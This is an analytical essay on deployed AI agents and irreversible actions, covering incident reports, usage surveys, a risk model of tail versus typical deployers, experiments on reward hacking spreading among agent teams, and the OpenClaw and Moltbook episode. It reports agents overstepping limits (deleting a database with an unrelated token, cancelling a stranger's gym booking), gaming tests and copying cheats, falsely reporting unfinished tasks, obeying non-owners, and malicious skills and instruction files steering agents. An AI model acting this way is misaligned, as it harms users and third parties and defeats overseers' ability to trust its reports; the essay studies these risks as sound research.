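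The agent was working on a routine task when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of the incident from Railway, which hosted the database. The token carried account-wide access, the broadest level available, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's setup process had not made the narrower options obvious. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours. The agent instead sent its command to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered all the data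 from its own disaster backups.

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent through that interface. The same command from the same agent would now be reversible. Reversibility depends heavily on the service that receives the command, and a company can sometimes add it later with a fairly small change. Railway's own agent also holds destructive changes until the user has reviewed them. An outside agent with a valid token can still order a deletion without anyone's approval, but the agent's owner has two days to notice.

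Other reports offer less evidence. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) described an agent that had reportedly wiped the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

Most of this would count as medium-stakes work under Stein's scoring. The losses were serious because of what the databases held and who relied on them, which an occupational rating can't capture. Agents can take high-consequence actions in software, where most of them already work, without moving into medicine or banking.

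### Health care, infrastructure and the military

In health care, Stein found only 186 servers, which made up about 1% of the total and less than 1% of downloads. The public medical tools mostly support the lower-stakes parts of a job. For example, an agent could use them to process a medical image but not to authorise a prescription. Some servers for managing medication exist, though, and hospitals may have private tools that a public search would miss.

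In medicine, agents can also do permanent harm even when they only read records. Agents already fetch patients' records, as Anthropic's February data showed, and Stein mentions mistakes by deployed agents that exposed hundreds of thousands of such records. A leaked diagnosis can't be made private again, so a hospital that gives an agent read-only access removes only part of the risk.

There is little public evidence of what agents do in infrastructure and military settings. Stein's catalogue contains 19 servers for managing energy and power systems and at least one for navigating drones. A published tool shows that somebody built a connection, but not whether a power company or an army uses it, or whether an operator must approve each command.

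Other failures can also be mistaken for accidents by agents. In November 2026, a series of outages in the United States hit banks, flights and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reported that the bank and NSA failures were linked to botched software patches. AI models had been finding security flaws faster than before, and technical teams were rushing to fix them before attackers could use them. Forlini doesn't describe an agent taking down a bank by itself, so these outages don't belong in a count of agent accidents.

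Human approval is a weak safeguard when staff are under pressure. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. If operators later let agents install the patches, this kind of approval would stop few mistakes.

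### A constant share of a growing total

Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible sounds reassuring, but a small share of a fast-growing total also grows fast. If N is the number of actions in a month and s is the share that are irreversible, the number of irreversible actions is

I = s × N

Suppose agents take 10 million actions a month and 0.8% of them, or 80,000, are irreversible. If use doubles every four months, which is much slower than the growth in Stein's downloads, agents would take 80 million actions a month after a year. At the same 0.8%, 640,000 of those would be irreversible. There would be eight times as many chances for a permanent mistake, even if people became no more willing to delegate irreversible actions.

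| Share irreversible after a year | Irreversible actions a month | Change from the start |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | none |
| 0.4% | 320,000 | 4 times |
| 0.8% | 640,000 | 8 times |
| 1.6% | 1,280,000 | 16 times |

To hold the number of irreversible actions steady, their share would have to fall to 0.1%. If a person takes 30 seconds to check each one, confirming them all would take about 670 hours a month at the starting volume and about 5,300 at the later one. If people don't put in those extra hours, the checks will become quicker and worse.

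The share of actions that are irreversible can also mislead. If agents begin to read twenty files instead of ten before sending each email, that share falls, even though they send just as many emails. The number of irreversible actions, preferably weighted by severity, is a better guide to when risks will arrive. Better models could reduce the harm by making fewer mistakes per action. But if the number of irreversible actions grew eightfold, models would have to make one-eighth as many mistakes per action to keep the number of permanent mistakes level.

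### What could slow the move

Programmers can run tests on new code and go back to an earlier version if they fail, but outside software it is often hard to tell whether an agent has done the job properly. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that tasks with easily checked results can go to an agent that nobody particularly trusts, whereas tasks that are hard to check need either a trusted agent or expensive human oversight. They suggest that in critical fields, the cost of monitoring an agent could make a human worker cheaper. For example, if a doctor checking an agent's choice of drug dose has to read the patient's notes and consider the alternatives anyway, the agent has saved little work.

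Unsettled liability may also deter organisations from giving agents high-consequence tasks. PocketOS's founder blamed Railway's tokens, and Amazon blamed its engineer's permissions. A small company can argue about fault after an incident, but a bank or hospital will want to know beforehand who pays. Tomašev and colleagues include assigning responsibility in their definition of delegation, and they want stricter limits on irreversible tasks than on reversible ones.

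Stein proposes that developers and regulators could require human authentication for consequential steps such as large transfers and legal registrations. That would slow agents where regulation is strong. But cryptocurrency has less oversight and fewer ways to reverse a payment, so strict rules for bank transfers might push some of agents' payments towards this more dangerous option.

These obstacles mostly apply when someone deliberately decides to hand over a high-stakes job. General-purpose tools make such a decision less necessary, since an agent that controls a browser can already use its owner's online bank. The scarcity of public medical tools therefore only weakly limits what agents can do in medicine. Specialised tools are also getting easier to make. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, not counting assistance that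 left no label.

Safeguards may also speed up the shift to high-consequence actions. A company that can undo a deletion for 48 hours has good reason to let an agent delete more. This is sensible where the undo works, but people may carry the habit over to services without one. Delay can also be risky. In the November outages, the technical teams knew that hurried patches could break things, but they hurried because they feared attackers more.

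In Yaron's survey, write access for agents spread before developers had agreed on how to control it. Human approval and restricted permissions were the most common safeguards, and there was no consensus on any others. The obstacles to giving agents access are strongest in hospitals, banks and utilities, where several people must agree first, and weakest for someone who owns the wallet or runs the database and can grant access without asking anyone.

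## Is timing set by typical organisations or by the few that take the most risk?

Forecasts of when agents will cause serious harm depend on which users the forecaster has in mind. The obstacles that slow down a hospital, for example, barely affect the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet. If serious harm must wait until typical organisations trust agents with important work, there may be years to prepare. This view is based on median adoption, meaning how the typical organisation uses agents. But harm can come as soon as a few careless or malicious users have a capable model, if those users are enough to cause it. This second view is based on tail deployers, the small share of users who give agents the most autonomy, the widest permissions or the most dangerous tasks.

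### Why slow adoption might delay harm

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the best-known argument for a long wait in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity and the internet did, but over decades. A new technology passes through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides use programming as an example. Researchers invent large language models, companies build them into products such as code editors, and individuals begin making simple apps. Society adapts last, perhaps with software tailored to each person.

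Better models do little to speed up the later stages, where the delays come from learning new skills, reorganising work and changing laws. Air traffic control, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They expect the longest delays in highly consequential work, largely because it is hard to show that a complex model will be safe there.

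The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that the benefits and risks of AI become real when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Companies and policymakers therefore have many chances to step in after a dangerous ability appears.

Models improved greatly over the next year, but the argument hardly changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but they expect AI to affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't want to preserve every such delay and think institutions need serious reform. They also think the most neglected defence is resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

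One of Narayanan's examples shows that adoption can be slow and then speed up suddenly. About a year after reasoning models appeared, 7% of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1% of its free users were using them on a given day, according to figures reported by O'Reilly. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use a reasoning model, and their use rose dramatically. Users' habits had slowed adoption for a year, and one product decision largely removed that obstacle. Reorganising a hospital takes longer, but other organisations can change the defaults in the products its staff use.

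### How typical organisations use agents

Adoption of agents is rising quickly, but most users still restrict them. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%, accounting for most of the increase. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems.

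The differences between industries partly fit the diffusion argument. Daily use was 55% in financial technology but only 31% in banking and financial services, and 17% in energy. Health care and government, at 36% and 35%, were closer to software development (44%) than the argument implies. But these groups are small, and someone who uses an agent at an energy company isn't necessarily giving it access to the grid.

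Stack Overflow's annual survey, with 30,903 responses, also found that developers were cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. In the detailed results, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it, and only 6.6% (949 people) trusted it for many tasks including important work decisions.

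Large organisations seem less prepared for the use of agents they are planning. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026. Only 21% said their organisation had mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring and a full record of its actions, but 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027. The respondents were directly involved in AI programmes, so they may be more optimistic than their colleagues.

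All these percentages depend on what respondents count as an agent. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 37% used only AI tools that were not autonomous, and by April 2026 this had fallen to 16%. That 21-point drop is three-quarters the size of the rise in agent use. Some people probably changed how they worked, but others may have kept using the same product and either gained new features or just started calling it an agent. GitHub Copilot, the most popular tool in the April survey, began by suggesting lines of code and now includes an agent. The two surveys also had different respondents.

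The October figures don't show how much of the growth was real. They put the use of coding agents at 66%, but only among people who already use AI. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* notes that Stack Overflow also reworded its main question in 2026 to ask about "AI tools or AI agents" together, and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. Yaron's survey of people who build with AI put agent use at about 95%. If any system that runs in a loop counts as an agent, so does a chatbot that searches the web several times before answering.

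A random sample of businesses, like those national statistical offices draw, would represent the typical firm better than any of these surveys. The most useful question for estimating timing would be how many agents can change something important without permission. The autopilot question comes closest, and the responses imply that at most 37% of respondents let agents run unattended more than rarely.

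### Why a few users might be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how resilient society becomes, rather than on slow adoption. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their argument about jobs but not their view of safety. Citing low business adoption as reassurance about cyberattacks therefore takes the diffusion argument further than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

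People who mean no harm can also bypass committee review, and usage records show a large gap between the boldest users and the rest. In Anthropic's February data, the 99.9th-percentile turn was about 60 times as long as the median.

A small group can dominate the expected number of failures if each of its sessions is risky enough. The figures in this example are invented:

| Use of agents | Sessions a day | Chance of a serious failure per session | Expected failures a day |
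|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised | 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |
| Unsupervised | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Supervised, after growing a hundredfold | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

At the start, unsupervised use makes up 0.1% of sessions but causes ten times as many serious failures as all supervised use. If every session were supervised, the average wait for the first serious failure would be about 100 days. With both kinds of use, it is about nine days.

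Then supervised use grows a hundredfold while unsupervised use stays the same, and the order reverses. Supervised sessions now cause ten times as many failures as unsupervised ones, even though each session is as safe as before. In general, the tail causes more failures as long as

p(tail) ÷ p(median) > N(median) ÷ N(tail)

where p is the chance of failure per session and N is the number of sessions. An unsupervised session in the example is 10,000 times as risky as a supervised one. Supervised sessions outnumber unsupervised ones by 1,000 to one at the start and by 100,000 to one at the end. If unsupervised use had grown just as fast, the order would never have changed.

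Even when typical organisations eventually cause failures more often than the few that take the most risk, those few have usually caused the first failure. If supervised use doubles every four months, supervised and unsupervised use would cause failures at equal rates after about 13 months. By then, one would expect about 40 failures from unsupervised use and 16 from supervised use. Typical users would later account for most of the harm, but the risk would have become real much earlier.

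The result depends heavily on how much riskier an unsupervised session is than a supervised one, and approval prompts alone cannot explain a 10,000-fold difference. The testers in Anthropic's experiment let through about 86% of dangerous commands, so removing such a person would raise the number carried out by a factor of only about 1.2. If the difference in risk were that small, the 0.1% of sessions without supervision would hardly matter.

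The organisations that take the most risk must therefore differ in other ways too. They might set more dangerous tasks, grant wider access, expose the agent to more hostile text and let it run for longer. If each of these made a session ten times as risky, and the effects multiplied, the four together would give the factor of 10,000. Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that some risky habits go together, but it can't show whether they combine to make a session ten, a thousand or ten thousand times as risky.

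### Which harms depend on which users

The few users who take the most risk matter most for harms that a single deployment can cause. One intruder with a capable agent can break into a company, and one agent with the wrong access token can delete a database. Other users' behaviour affects how often such harms occur, but the first can occur even if all of those users are careful.

Some attacks have bottlenecks that giving an agent more freedom will not remove. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. A reckless user with a capable model meets only some of the conditions for harm, and suppliers can make the others harder to meet, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

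Other harms become serious only when there are many ordinary users. Suppose a faulty update causes one session in a thousand to corrupt its owner's records. It would damage ten sets of records across the 10,000 unsupervised sessions in the earlier example, but up to 10,000 on the same day across ten million supervised sessions, depending on how many errors the supervisors catch. Repair firms and backup services could easily handle ten cases but might not cope with thousands.

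Dependence on agents also follows median adoption. A hobbyist whose agent stops working for a day can do the job by hand. But if most hospitals in a region use agents to schedule surgery and no longer employ enough people who can do it, a day's outage would disrupt surgery across the region. Each hospital could supervise its agent properly and still lose the staff who could do the scheduling without it.

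Oversight can weaken just as gradually, as a company adds agents until its managers can only skim the requests. Deloitte's figures are most worrying for this risk, because if organisations expand their use of agents before they have monitoring and records in place, many could lose track of what their agents do at around the same time. The diffusion argument is also strongest here, because slow adoption delays the harm and gives managers time to build controls.

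### How agents copy each other's cheating

When agents share work, one agent's behaviour can also change how others behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, fixed the plan for each experiment in advance and tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each live session that submitted work counts as one agent, so a model working over several rounds is counted several times.

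Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents were instructed not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail the test or report the fault. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test.

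When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file showing teammates' earlier submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents not given it.

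Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. The rejected entry still showed them code that passed the test.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' previous code. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network, and did not label any submission as accepted. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without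 one.

That last comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with labels, in which Vaid showed different groups identical code and changed only what the file said about it. Neighbours can also influence each other in ways other than copying. In a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%, even though there was no cheating to copy.

These results undermine the assumption that each session has a fixed chance of failure. A developer who tested this model alone would expect about seven of 100 agents to cheat. If all 100 saw an accepted cheat, the experiments suggest about 94 would cheat. Larger teams are also more likely to include an agent that starts cheating without seeing another do it. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one would be about 4% in a team of four and 92% in a team of 256.

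It is uncertain how far these results apply to real companies. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for 80% of the agents, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every task was a programming problem that agents could pass only by cheating, whereas most real tasks have an honest solution. Models also differed greatly. Every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see such a cheat.

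The habit did not always last either. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Most workplaces are not yet much exposed to this kind of spread. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 69% of respondents used a single agent, while 16% used several overlapping or coordinated ones. Heavy users will probably meet the problem first. It would become widespread only if typical organisations began running teams of agents that build on each other's accepted work. Even then, those organisations could reduce it with little effort. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and sending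 warnings before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the file had already marked it as accepted.

### What could limit the tail

Many people who give their agents great freedom have no critical systems for them to damage. A hobbyist's agent might empty a small wallet or delete a family's photographs, but it wouldn't disrupt a city's water supply. If only one in a hundred of the unsupervised sessions in the example could reach anything important enough for a serious failure, expected serious failures from unsupervised use would fall from 0.1 to 0.001 a day, one-tenth of the figure for supervised use.

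The example also assumes that every failure does the same damage. If a failure in a supervised session at a bank or hospital did ten times as much damage as one in the tail, the two groups would cause the same expected harm from the start. If it did more than ten times as much, typical organisations would cause more harm, although the tail's smaller failures would still come sooner. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the people who supervise least also control valuable systems, which can't be learned from counts of auto-approved sessions.

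These objections are stronger for accidents than for misuse. A criminal doesn't need to own anything valuable to attack somebody else's systems, and a hospital that has never adopted an agent can still be attacked with one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended systems at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. AI developers are an exception even for accidents, because they give their agents unusual freedom and also have very valuable systems.

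Early failures may also protect everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a brief period in the internet's history when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Agent accidents have already led to similar fixes, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. In the example, the tail causes about 40 failures before supervised use catches up. If each one led to a fix that removed 5% of the remaining risk from supervised sessions, that risk would by then be about 13% of its original level.

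Such learning depends on somebody noticing the failure, tracing its cause and changing a product that other people use. It works less well when it relies on users becoming more careful, since developers in Wu's survey who had heard of a problem tended to check actions less closely. There may also be little time to learn from attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. A company can add an undo button to its own service in that time, but replacing old software in thousands of schools and hospitals takes much longer.

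## What did the OpenClaw and Moltbook craze of early 2026 show?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant that runs continuously on its owner's computer. In late January 2026, it grew from a hobby project to tens of thousands of installations in about two weeks. A small group of users can determine when a risk arrives, and OpenClaw's spread shows how quickly such a group can form. OpenClaw also led to Moltbook, a social network for agents, which drew more attention but turned out to be much less than it seemed.

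### How OpenClaw works

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project that relayed WhatsApp messages, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). The owner chooses a model, such as Claude or one that runs on the same machine as OpenClaw. A central process, the gateway, connects that model to files, tools and at least 15 messaging services, so the owner can text the agent from a phone.

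The agent can also act when nobody has texted it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. It also describes scheduled jobs that run at set times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. The agent keeps its memory and operating instructions in text files that it can edit, so a bad instruction that gets into those files can outlast the conversation it came from.

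Owners extend the agent with "skills", which are folders of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts to run. ClawHub, the public library of skills, held more than 5,700 by early February. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that an agent follows a skill's instructions with all of the agent's access. On a personal computer, that access covers every local file, credential and service by default, so installing OpenClaw can grant very wide permissions in one step.

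### How fast it spread

Steinberger first called the program Clawdbot. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. That week, Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, saw the number of publicly reachable installations rise from about 1,000 to 21,639. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that most of them required an access token, so a stranger could find the control panel but not necessarily use it. The count excludes installations whose owners kept the panel private, as the documentation recommended.

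Later counts vary widely. By 9 February, the security-rating firm SecurityScorecard had found 28,663 internet addresses with exposed control panels, and its count of installations later passed 40,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). SecurityScorecard put the February peak at 135,000. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) found 63,070 in Censys data on 31 March. But a security executive who searched Censys at about the same time got almost half a million, according to Claw Times, and *ASTELD* (2026) repeats that figure.

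The two searches used the same company's data but differ by a factor of about eight, so they can't both be counts of live installations. The lower figure is more credible because CyberDesserts published its query and included only machines that had responded to a recent scan. If it is right, exposure roughly halved between February and the end of March. CyberDesserts attributes the drop to the security warnings, but adds that hiding the control panel removes an installation from the count without reducing what the agent can do.

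Institutions reacted more slowly than users. On 11 March, about six weeks after the surge, Chinese authorities barred state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices and told bank employees to declare any copies they already had. That was quick for a government, but local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were meanwhile subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw. Many people also ignored Steinberger's warning, reported by Enterprise Security Tech, that "most non-techies should not install this".

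Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow adoption, such as the need to reorganise work and prove that a system is safe, hardly applied to OpenClaw. To run it, an individual needed a computer, an account with a model provider and some patience with the installation. Surveys of organisations would have missed most of the surge, because it was over before a typical survey could be sent out.

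### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

On 28 January, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where agents post and humans can only read. Owners connected their agents by installing a skill that added an item to each agent's heartbeat checklist, telling it to fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them.

Accounts on Moltbook were soon debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk thought the singularity was beginning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, at first found the site "incredible" but then called it "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such agents on their own computers (Roytburg, 2026, *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*).

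Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within three days. The cloud-security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site didn't limit registrations or check whether an "agent" was an AI. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had, since a few automated scripts could have created most of the accounts.

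The numbers are smaller still if we count activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) searched posts and comments from the first fourteen days for accounts that posted at regular intervals, as an agent on a timer would.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---:|
| Registered agents, as claimed by Moltbook | 1,500,000 |
| Human owners in Wiz's data | about 17,000 |
| Accounts in Li's fourteen-day data | 55,932 |
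| Accounts with at least five posts | 9,838 |
| Accounts with at least five posts at regular intervals | 1,510 |

The last figure is about a thousandth of the first. It leaves out agents that ran on schedule but rarely posted, so the number of self-running agents was probably higher. Even so, using the registration figure to measure exposure would have overstated it by a factor of ten or more.

### How much did the agents do by themselves?

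Li's method relies on the heartbeat. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can tell it to post at any moment. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li scored accounts by how irregularly they posted, so an account that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%), leaving 29.9% unclear. This measure could be tested when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

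The test shows that irregular accounts tended to have attentive owners, but it doesn't show who decided what they posted. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw's heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run, so an agent could also post irregularly when nobody was touching it. And a person can write a script that posts at regular intervals. Li's percentages are therefore rough, and could be too high or too low.

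The evidence on the famous posts is stronger, and it shows that much of what alarmed people in the first week was staged. Li traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with irregular accounts, one followed from the platform's own design and one was mixed. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, traced several popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed. Four accounts, posting within a second of each other, wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data until Moltbook intervened.

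Moltbook also influenced the agents' behaviour through its instruction files. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, collected over 40 days, with archived copies of those files. The agents' behaviour changed immediately when Moltbook set a firm limit or added a step to their checklist, but they ignored encouragement to upvote good posts until that became a checklist step too. A redesign of the checklist in March halved the number of daily posts.

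The agents socialised little beyond the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and that only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part barely changed how agents behaved. This offers some reassurance that agents left together won't spontaneously organise. But it also means that whoever controls the instruction file can redirect every agent that fetches it.

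Moltbook is also weak evidence of how agents behave when they work together. In Vaid's later experiments, agents readily copied a teammate's cheat once it had been accepted. But those agents shared a task and stood to gain from copying, whereas agents on Moltbook gained nothing by agreeing with each other.

It is harder to tell whether agents acted on each other's posts. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for words such as "run", "use" and "must", and found at least one in 18.4% of them. Those posts drew a higher share of warnings in reply than other posts did. But the search doesn't isolate risky instructions, since it would also count harmless phrases such as "use a calendar". Manik and Wang also had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction. They treated all the content as written by agents, which Wiz's findings contradict, so some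 of the cautious replies may have come from people.

*Agents of Chaos* is better evidence about what OpenClaw agents do, because the researchers ran the agents themselves. Twenty researchers spent two weeks working with six agents and trying to mislead them. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and isolated virtual machines. Some disclosed private information or obeyed people who were not their owners. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret but did not check that the secret was gone. Several reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

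The agents showed little initiative, though. They could have used the heartbeat and scheduled jobs to plan long projects, but very rarely did, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Bugs explain part of this, although the pattern continued after the researchers fixed their set-up. So in February 2026, the danger came mainly from agents following instructions, including from people who had no right to give them. Models have improved a lot since, so this may not hold for current ones.

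In a post on the OpenClaw website, Steinberger objects to how the study presented its results. He says the researchers disabled guardrails and gave the agents broad control of their machines, when OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent. He has a point, because we can't infer from eleven selected failures under loose settings how often a default installation fails. But an agent that reads its owner's email receives messages from strangers even if only one person is meant to give it instructions.

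### Open doors and malicious skills

Moltbook's database held about 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing keys to paid AI services. Anyone could read it and change posts. The ability to change posts was more serious, because thousands of agents with access to their owners' computers were reading them. Schlicht had said that AI wrote all of the site's code. Wiz contacted him on the evening of 31 January, and he closed every gap in a little over three hours.

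Criminals put malware in the skills library within days of the surge. Koi Security, a firm that audits software, disclosed a campaign of malicious skills on 1 February. By 5 February, the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The skills stole saved passwords, access keys and data from cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish one.

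Estimates of how common malicious skills were vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's March estimate of more than 800, or roughly 20% of ClawHub, and a study that confirmed only 157 among 98,380 skills from several libraries, or 0.16%. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 on ClawHub by hand, but its researchers lacked time to review everything their scanner had flagged. Bulk uploads explain part of the gap. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns using conventional malware.

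The share of malicious skills matters less than how many people installed them, and these studies count uploads rather than installations. ClawHub's download figures aren't a reliable measure of installations either, because the attackers inflated them to make their skills look popular.

### Were there real losses?

Some harm is certain, because keys and email addresses were exposed and criminals published working tools for theft, but there is little evidence of actual victims. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but those machines may have been compromised before OpenClaw was installed. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation of a serious flaw that OpenClaw had patched in late January. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) states more firmly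 that OpenClaw's weaknesses have led to actual security incidents. There is no reliable public total of victims or stolen money, and no record of a catastrophe.

The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose none of the 21,639 installations in the January count led to a catastrophe, and anyone would have noticed if one had. If the installations were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe per installation would be about one in 7,000. At that rate, half a million similar installations could produce about 70 catastrophes.

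### A stranger's place at the gym

In August 2026, an ordinary request led to an accident without a malicious skill or an exposed control panel. A Melbourne man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. Andrew was also fourth on a waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

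The agent discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's place on the waitlist. It cancelled the place of the person at the head of the list, then told Andrew that he had moved up to third. He asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not. The stranger could rejoin only at the back, and apparently nobody told them they had lost their place. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the software checked who was allowed to book a class or join the queue, but not who was allowed to remove someone.

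OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the agent was powered by Claude and describes the case partly as misuse. "Accident" fits better, since Andrew hadn't asked for the cancellation and tried to reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, also treated the behaviour as unintended. Its notice (ASD, 2026) cites the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted.

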